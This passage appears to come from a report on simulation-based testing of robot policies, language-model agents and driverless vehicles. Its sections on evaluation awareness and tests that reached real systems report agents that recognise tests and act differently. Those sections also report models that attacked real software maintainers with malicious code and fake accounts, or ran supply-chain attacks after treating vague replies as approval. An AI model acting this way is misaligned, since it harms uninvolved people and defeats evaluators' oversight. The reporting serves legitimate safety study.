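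Tests with a physical robot arm gave similar results. For 65 of 71 failed attempts to move a cup, a video model adapted to the scene with only successful demonstrations made predictions closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. This measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. In a separate set of 15 failed movements, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, while human raters counted 8.

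Further training on altered movements, including failures, helped. In two tests with 30 failed movements altogether, the model made 10 success-like predictions, compared with 27 for a model given the same amount of further training on successful demonstrations alone. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the added training improves the ranking of policies.

The reviewer can run a similar check by replaying real failures in the video model and counting how many turn into successes. She should also replay real successes, because a model that gives almost every movement a low score would pass the first check. On another group of LIBERO tasks, the same model scored only 2.5% of failed movements above 0.5, but it also scored nearly all successful movements at 0.5 or less.

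To check whether the model responds too weakly to actions, she can start from one photograph and send very different commands. If the mug rises when the gripper stays open, or reaches the box when the arm doesn't move, the predicted video isn't following the commands. Unusual commands are the most important to test, because a failing policy is likely to produce movements that are rare in the training data.

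A model may also miss the point at which a policy starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in an object's position, angle or size that caused a large change in success in the physics simulator. They tested seven video models on 60 such changes, and the models underestimated the effect in 400 of 420 cases. In one task, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

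Policies also failed in different ways in the video models. In the physics simulator, one policy that had to arrange blocks by size failed to grasp the small block in 66% of episodes and failed while placing it in 16%. In one video model, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on that video model would work on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping them.

Success bias doesn't always make the overall score too high. The Veo simulator's success rates were too low, perhaps because objects behaved unrealistically on contact. Errors in both directions can also cancel out, as they nearly did in the replayed rope-threading episodes.

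### Automated judging

RoboWorld uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to score the videos because people would take a long time to watch thousands of them. GPT-4o receives one frame per second and a written scale. A completed task earns 5 points, and an approach without contact earns 2. If the object breaks apart at the moment of contact, the episode earns 3 to credit the policy's progress up to that point.

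This scale helped rank the policies. The rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.970, compared with 0.922 when the judge only recorded success or failure. It fell to 0.862 when the judge used the wrist camera to assess success as well as to spot faulty video. With eight policies, however, these differences amount to a few adjacent policies swapping places in the ranking. Like other partial scores, scores on this scale can't support the invented company's 90% claim.

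In a check of about 100 videos, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than people's. It sometimes gave 4 or 5 points when almost nothing in the scene had changed. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the correlation with RoboArena from 0.989 to 0.944, so the ranking didn't depend heavily on which model did the scoring. But two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right.

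As with any automatic scorer, the reviewer should check a random sample by hand. She can also give the judge still videos and real recordings with known outcomes. If the judge passes a share $s$ of true successes and a share $f$ of true failures, a measured success rate $m$ corresponds to a corrected rate of

$$\frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 98% of successes and 40% of failures. A measured success rate of 92% is then corrected to $0.52/0.58$, or just under 90%. To estimate $f$ well, she needs enough failures in the sample, so she may have to add some. The correction removes only the judge's errors, not the video model's.

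Zhang and colleagues used two vision-language models to judge whether episodes had succeeded. The models agreed on 90.1% of videos, and a human expert decided the rest. The 9.9% disagreement rate is about as large as the 10% failure rate that the invented company's claim allows.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the invented company trains both its policy and a video model on recordings from dry kitchens. The policy grips a wet glass as if it were dry. The recordings contain no wet glasses slipping, so the video model generates a secure grip. The simulated test shows a success, but the real glass falls. A physics simulator could make the same mistake, but its friction values can come from measurements that weren't used to train the policy.

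Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting arrangements from the video model's own training distribution, so their experiments can't show how serious this problem is. Choromanski and colleagues tested unfamiliar conditions more directly. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes in the real world and ran five policies in them.

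For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance the most and soft toys the least. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, though it comes from only a few conditions. The videos also suggested why new objects caused trouble, since the policy reached for a familiar banana when the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush.

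The same team used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In one video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both failures happened again when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. These examples show that the simulator can reveal real hazards, but they don't show how many it misses.

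So a video model doesn't have to share all of its policy's blind spots. Veo was trained on a large collection of general videos before the robot data, which probably helped with unfamiliar objects. But all of these changes were visible in the starting image. A greasy worktop or an unusually heavy pan may look ordinary, so these tests provide little evidence about such cases.

RoboWorld also edited its starting images to test policies in extreme settings, such as spacecraft and mines. The policies' scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with their ordinary RoboArena scores, so the new surroundings hardly changed the simulated ranking. Nobody ran the policies in a real spacecraft or mine, so the result doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

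*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes using the training data to judge whether a video model can be trusted to rank actions. It uses importance weights to measure how well the data supports those actions. If the simulated arm often makes movements that are rare in the data, the reviewer has a reason to distrust the model even when its videos look realistic. She would need access to the training data to check this.

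Real trials are the most direct way to find shared blind spots, and they should include wet glasses, heavy pans and other conditions missing from the training data. The reviewer could also use the video model's results in the correction from the previous section. The three comparisons with real robots don't show how many real trials this would save, because they report correlations across policies or types of change, not across scenarios for a single policy.

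## Testing language-model agents with simulated users and tools

A language-model agent is a policy that reads text and chooses what to write next or which program to run. Suppose the invented company sells its robot arms online and uses one to handle returns. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order, checks the rules for returns and issues the refund. A closed-loop test therefore needs a simulated customer who answers the agent's questions and simulated tools that respond to its commands. Other tests may also need simulated files, websites, colleagues or agents.

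The reviewer can run a copy of real software, such as the company's order system, on made-up data. She can also have another language model write the replies, much as a video model generates the robot's next image. Real software records every refund but takes time to set up. A language model can play almost any customer or tool from a short description, but its replies may not reflect a refund made three messages earlier.

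### Customer-service tasks in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The databases and tools are ordinary programs, and a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent has to learn this by asking, while following the shop's rules, such as the rule that items from a delivered order can be returned or exchanged only once.

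An episode counts as a success if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount saved. The researchers therefore had to write instructions that allow only one outcome. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones that the agent rarely or never solved. An agent can still pass after breaking some rules, for example by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm it.

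A shop with thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

A task's pass^k score is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. Suppose an agent tries three tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 9 and 5 times. Each task's ten attempts contain 210 different groups of four. All 210 contain only successes for the first task, compared with 126 for the second and 5 for the third. The average success rate is 80%, but pass^4 averaged across the tasks is only 54%. The average *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds,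 is 99%. Pass@4 is useful to a programmer who can try four solutions and keep one that works, but a customer gets only one attempt.

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. Pass^8 would be 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others. So the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but many of the agent's successes were also unreliable. Repeating each task more times gives a better measure of this consistency, but adds little to the effective sample size for a claim about new requests.

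Newer versions of *τ-bench* make the simulated customers more varied. *τ²-bench*, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, as in technical support. *τ-trait*, which *CAST* (2026) describes, gives customers different personalities and adds telecom and telehealth domains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still uses the original, partly because customer service naturally produces failures such as agents giving false information or breaking rules. Current scores on the original depend heavily on which model simulates the customer.

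### Simulated customers and real people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that many studies used simulated users but few compared them directly with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues made such a comparison on all 165 τ-bench tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They recruited 451 people online to play the customers, three for each task, and also tried 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

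The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with some. The human figure is uncertain by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gap, about 14 points, though the typical gap is smaller. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate people than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

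The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the details at once, while people often gave only some and waited for the agent to ask for more. The table compares messages written by people with messages written by GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
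| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Better instructions may not help much either. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to act more like the real participants made some of its behavior more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

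Part of the gap in success rates may come from the scoring. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and judged 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. For example, if a participant strayed from the instruction and accepted a refund to a different card, the database would end up in the wrong state even though the agent had done what the participant asked. A simulated customer that follows instructions more closely would cause fewer of these apparent failures.

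The participants were also playing a role, and most were English speakers in the United States. Customers waiting for their own money may be less patient. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The hypothetical reviewer could also treat the repeated tasks as paired trials and use them to correct the simulated success rate.

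### Simulated tools

*SynthTools* (2025) describes how a language model can simulate a tool. The model receives the tool's specification and the current state of the task, checks whether the agent's command is valid, and writes either an error message or a plausible result. Another language model checks thousands of these replies, and people inspect fewer.

A model that simulates tools has to keep its replies consistent, which is hard because one command can change several things. Cancelling an order, for example, might change the stock, the refund, the delivery and the customer's loyalty points. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites evidence that language models predict a program's behaviour less accurately as the number of linked changes grows. It tests simulators one step at a time: a model receives the current state and a command, and a program checks its predictions. This shows how often individual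 replies are wrong, but a wrong reply early in an episode can affect every later one.

Simulated tools based only on documentation can miss details of how the real ones behave. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares real and simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The researchers restored the exact state before each recorded command, so different starting states couldn't explain differences in the replies. Simulators built from documentation gave generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. Adding information from the tools' observed behaviour roughly tripled the replies' similarity to the real ones on two text-similarity measures.

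*Gecko* (2026) measures how simulated tool replies affect the grading of agents. A language model judged whether an agent had completed each task. It correctly labelled 96.7% of successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures in both cases. For an agent that completes 90% of its tasks, switching to simulated tools would therefore lower the measured success rate from 88% to 83%. Simulated customers, by contrast, usually made agents look better.

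Neither study provides much evidence about rare, expensive failures. Suppose once in every 2,000 refunds, the invented company's payment service sends the money but loses the connection before confirming it. The agent tries again and pays the customer twice. Fifty recorded refunds would have only a 2.5% chance of including this fault, and the documentation may not mention it. A language model simulating the payment service would probably confirm the refund.

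A simulator may also hide the effects of an unexpected command. The simulator in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) stores replies for the commands that a correct solution needs. If an agent sends any other command, it gets the same default reply whatever the situation. An agent that tried to refund every order might therefore get the same reply as one that misspelled a product name, so reviewers should check the commands as well as the replies. They can also make the simulated tools lose connections, return old data or carry out a command twice, though they can only add faults that someone has thought of.

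### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the company doesn't exist or the customer's messages are unusually tidy. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If the agent then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will underestimate how often it fails in real use.

It has become common in some tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In 2026, Apollo found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. The tests and models differed, so the two results don't show a trend.

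Such rates may miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examines models' internal activations. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier using these activations would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50% for guessing. But the classifier may be detecting differences in style that have no effect on what the model does.

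Agents with access to a computer can find more clues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran an agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be sealed off. AISI reported in April 2026 that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence. A 2024 study found that models shifted towards what they took to be the goal of their training when they thought they were being observed. A 2025 study of 25 models found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five. A 2026 study found that models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment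 Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore treat test recognition as something to measure separately from misbehaviour.

If an agent recognises some episodes as tests, its test results could understate how often it breaks rules elsewhere. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of test episodes. If it recognises 41% of the episodes as tests and never breaks the rule in those, it breaks the rule in about 17% of the others. The reviewer can compare the two groups, but a difference wouldn't prove that recognition caused it, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones with the least incentive to break the rule.

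### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In several tests in 2026, agents reached real systems, sometimes from environments that the testers believed were isolated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.

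AISI had an incident of its own in July, though it had given its agents internet access on purpose. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use the internet. AISI found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

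AISI later restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model's reasoning often included the false conclusion that the target was simulated. Since clear evidence to the contrary made no difference, that conclusion may have been a justification for the attacks rather than their cause. If so, a more realistic scenario might not have changed the model's behavior.

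Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from a point before the attack on the project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These results come from one incident and may not apply to other models.

### What a simulated attack rate means

In September 2026 AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would also attack targets outside a test's limits (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Language models simulated the entire environment, so none of the agent's commands reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate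 was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

The simulated replies probably affected these rates. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might well have refused. The model still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were within the test's limits.

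The result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacks in situations like these, and does so more often than the older models. It doesn't mean that 29.2% of the model's real tasks would lead to an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 real tasks resembles AISI's scenarios and that the usual safeguards stop 95% of attacks. The rate in real use would then be

$$0.0001 \times 0.292 \times 0.05 \approx 1.5 \text{ per million tasks}.$$

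AISI's test provides only the middle number, which may not hold outside the simulation. The institute says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

In the July incident, which involved real targets, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the limits in 1 of its 35 runs (2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 15%). That interval includes the simulated rate of 6.3%, but also much higher and lower rates. The real and simulated rates also come from different tasks and count different actions, so the comparison is too weak to show that the simulation was accurate.

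OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The security company Socket reports two of those tests in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

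All of these results could be correct, because the tests used different scenarios. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, while the coding tasks came from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra may be safer in everyday programming and more dangerous in a difficult hacking task. A company that wants to use the model to handle refunds can't use either kind of test to estimate how often the model will fail at that job.

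### Comparing simulated tests with real use

Testers can make a scenario more realistic by replacing the language models that simulate the tools with real software. AISI did this in a later test of whether agents could take over a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Even a network of real software can make a task easier than it should be. AISI's network ran real Windows systems but had no human defenders, employees or cloud services, and a mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

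Taking scenarios from records of real use makes tests more realistic and helps with choosing scenarios, but the records have the same limits as recorded traffic. A language model still has to play the customer once the agent asks a question that isn't in the records, and the records leave out customers who gave up before contacting the shop. An agent may also recognize that it is being tested even when the tasks are real. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports its safety tests, lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and states that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

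The most direct check is to compare the simulated score with results from *monitored deployment*, in which the agent serves real customers while people or programs watch for mistakes. The invented company could start with a small share of its customers and have an employee approve each refund before it is paid. The company should record what the agent tried to do, because counting only completed refunds would hide the mistakes the employee caught. It could then run the same requests in the simulator to see whether the simulator predicts the agent's real mistakes.

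Monitoring a small deployment is likely to catch common mistakes but miss rare ones. GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags, or about 6 per 10,000 coding tasks. If that were also its rate in real use, a company that monitored 1,000 tasks would more likely than not see none.

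## Simulation as evidence for approving driverless vehicles

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in Europe, an approval authority has to certify that the design meets the legal requirements, a procedure called *type approval*. No authority can test a driverless vehicle in every road situation, so it has to decide how far to trust the manufacturer's simulations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for this decision. It covers automated parking and vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, adding requirements for automated parking but leaving the general test list and the rules for simulators unchanged.

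### Scenarios and physical tests

The manufacturer first declares the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which it intends the vehicle to drive. It must then cover a minimum set of situations that can occur there, such as lane changes, turns across traffic and pedestrians crossing the road. It must also add its own scenarios, including ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's parts. When it chooses exact values for a scenario template, it needs evidence for its assumptions. It shouldn't limit the values for critical scenarios to those in existing databases, since going beyond them helps cover situations that nobody has recorded yet.

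The manufacturer has to show that its vehicle won't increase risk compared with a manually driven vehicle, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. Without the second condition, a vehicle with a good average could pass despite, for example, a high crash rate with cyclists.

Simulations can count as evidence, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but the authority cannot approve a vehicle on simulations alone. It must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except those outside the vehicle's operational design domain. The track tests include keeping in lane for at least five minutes, following another vehicle, and avoiding cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The road tests cover junctions, roundabouts and roadworks, among other things. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and other settings, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the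 vehicle to the test.

These tests are too few to establish a failure rate. The collision-avoidance list has 14 entries, and they aren't a random sample of dangerous situations. Even if they were, passing all 14 would rule out only failure rates above 19%. Most of the evidence about other situations will therefore come from simulation.

### How the authority judges the simulator

A *credibility assessment* is a documented judgement that a simulator is good enough for one stated use. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to record its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which follows these steps:

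1. The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, and links each result to a version.
2. It shows that the people who check and use the simulator have the necessary training and experience.
3. It documents the data behind the simulator's models, how it fitted the models to the data, and what the simulator produced. It must be able to repeat a random simulation exactly.
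4. It describes the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits, and justifies how much disagreement with reality it will tolerate.
5. It considers how much harm a simulator error could cause and how strongly the results influence the vehicle. The answer determines whether a tool needs the full assessment.
6. It checks the code, estimates numerical errors and runs a sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that matter most.
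7. It compares simulated results with real ones, for separate parts such as sensors and brakes, for the complete system, or both.
8. It estimates how uncertain the results are, given the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and modelling assumptions, and adds safety margins where necessary.

The authority then assesses the handbook and may run physical tests of its own. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the EU's general law on vehicle approval, also requires a physical test so that its results can be compared with the model's. If the manufacturer later changes the model in a way that could invalidate the comparison, it must tell the authority, which can demand a new comparison.

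None of these steps sets a numerical threshold for accuracy or a required number of scenarios. The manufacturer sets its own threshold and has to explain why it is strict enough for the purpose of the test. This is reasonable because the error that matters depends on what the test is meant to show. But an authority that thinks a threshold is too generous has no official figure to cite, and two authorities could accept different standards.

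### One cut-in, from simulation to test track

The regulation is much more exact about the vehicle's behaviour. A *cut-in* happens when another road user moves into the vehicle's lane just ahead of it. If the other road user is slower, the *time to collision* is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The vehicle has to avoid a crash if the time to collision, measured once the other road user is more than 30 cm into the lane, is above

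$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the vehicle's maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), $\rho$ the delay before it starts to brake (0.1 seconds) and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). Braking at $\beta$ removes the speed difference over a distance of $v_{\text{rel}}^2/(2\beta)$, and dividing by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the first term. The other two terms allow for the delays. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

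With a speed difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 0.94 seconds. It rises to 1.9 seconds if passengers are standing or don't wear seat belts, because the formula then assumes much gentler braking. For automated parking, where speeds can't exceed 30 km/h, the 2026 amendment is stricter and requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions.

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless minibus whose passengers all wear seat belts. It writes a cut-in template and simulates all 3,600 combinations of five speed differences, 20 gaps, four sideways speeds, three road users (car, motorcycle and bicycle) and three movements (steady, accelerating and braking). Like the pairwise set of kitchens, these runs can show where the minibus crashes but not how often it would crash in use.

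The simulated minibus has the delays in the formula but brakes a little harder, at 7 m/s². It avoids every crash it is required to avoid. The company then stages some of the cut-ins on a track with a soft dummy car and compares when braking starts on the track and in simulation, one of the measures the regulation suggests. The real minibus starts to brake 0.08 seconds later than the simulated one, because its radar takes longer to confirm that the car is changing lanes. The company had decided to tolerate errors of up to 0.1 seconds, so the simulator passes.

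The table gives the shortest time to collision, in seconds, at which the minibus can avoid a car driving at a steady speed. The minibus complies only if this time is no longer than the legal limit.

| Speed difference | Legal limit | Simulated minibus | Real minibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
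| 50 km/h | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.32 |

At 10 and 20 km/h, the real minibus breaks the rule. Its stronger brakes save it little time when the speed difference is small, so a delay of 0.08 seconds uses up the margin. The company's tolerance was too loose for these cut-ins, though it would have been strict enough at 50 km/h.

An authority that only counted crashes on the track would probably miss the problem. At 20 km/h, the delay in braking causes an avoidable crash only if the gap to the car falls within a range about 8 cm wide, but the delay shows up in every run, including those without a crash. The authority should therefore ask for braking times as well as outcomes, and choose some track tests where the simulated margin is smallest.

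The company can now make the radar software faster and correct the delay in the simulator. It has to save the corrected simulator as a new version and should repeat the 3,600 runs and the track tests.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved two sets of rules with closely matching technical requirements for driverless vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

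Their legal status differs. Members of the 1998 agreement established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It applies to manufacturers once a country writes it into national law. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the United States planned to publish the draft for public comment, and that China had based its own, more detailed rules on it.

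Before Regulation No. 185 can take effect, members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object, under a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It won't apply in countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected wait as "roughly one month", which doesn't match the notice.

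Both sets of rules require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. According to UN News, the vehicle has to drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer needs evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, and has to show that its test environments are credible. A June amendment to the global regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limits.

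The UN rules also seem to leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Foretellix, which has a commercial interest in the subject, interprets Regulation No. 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* as requiring a documented method for choosing scenarios rather than a set number of miles or test cases. The European Commission proposed guidance that asks manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose for testing how a vehicle responds when it needs to fall back to a safe state. The proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This seems a step backwards, since those methods are the clearest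 way to justify a number.

The authority's own tests may also differ from those in the EU regulation. Another Commission proposal, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow the authority to run its confirmatory tests in simulation if they are within the toolchain's scope. If an authority repeated the minibus's cut-ins in the manufacturer's simulator, it would get the same wrong braking time. The guidance is still a draft, which the forum could adopt in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

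### An international standard for simulators

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published in autumn 2026, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for judging a simulator. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international qualification scheme for virtual tests of automated vehicles. The standard can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

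The scheme assesses how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. In the minibus example, the simulator performed badly because it started braking too early. Even after the company corrects that, a programmer could introduce a fault in development by changing the tyre model without comparing the simulator with the track again. A tester could also misuse the simulator by relying on it to approve the minibus for rain when the company had checked it only on dry roads.

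The method may need to change as simulators change. Daniel Quirke of the driverless-car company Wayve welcomed the standard but told Highways News that he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

### Leaving uncertainty until after approval

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation leaves the risks of driverless vehicles unresolved at type approval, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on sale. Road tests and monitoring after sale remove the boundary between testing a vehicle and using it, so the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory". This criticism may apply even more to the UN rules, if they rely on monitoring as much as Japan's representative suggested.

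The regulation's safety target supports part of his argument. The European Commission suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, far more than any manufacturer could drive before approval. Simulation can't confirm the rate either, because there are too few real crashes to check its estimate against.

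This is also the best argument for monitoring. If regulators demanded proof of the death rate before approval, they would never approve a driverless vehicle, even one much safer than human drivers. They can limit the danger by allowing only a small fleet at first. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. If it added that many at the start of each year and each vehicle drove ten hours a day, the fleet would have driven 30 million hours in just under three years. The operational design domain limits the danger further by keeping vehicles out of conditions their makers haven't prepared for.

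Starting small doesn't resolve the objection that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part, and it protects them only if the monitoring works. Much of the information comes from the manufacturer, which must notify the authorities without delay of any crash that causes an injury requiring medical assistance, report certain other safety problems within a month, and submit a full report every year. The authorities can request the underlying data.

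Each annual report has to show that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment, but the regulation doesn't specify how to compare the two. A manufacturer could make the comparison much more informative by predicting the rate of common events as well as deaths. Suppose the minibus company's simulator predicts two emergency stops for cut-ins per 1,000 hours, or about 200 in 100,000 hours. If the vehicles made 300 in that time, the authority would know that the simulator was wrong about cut-ins long before there were enough deaths to show it.
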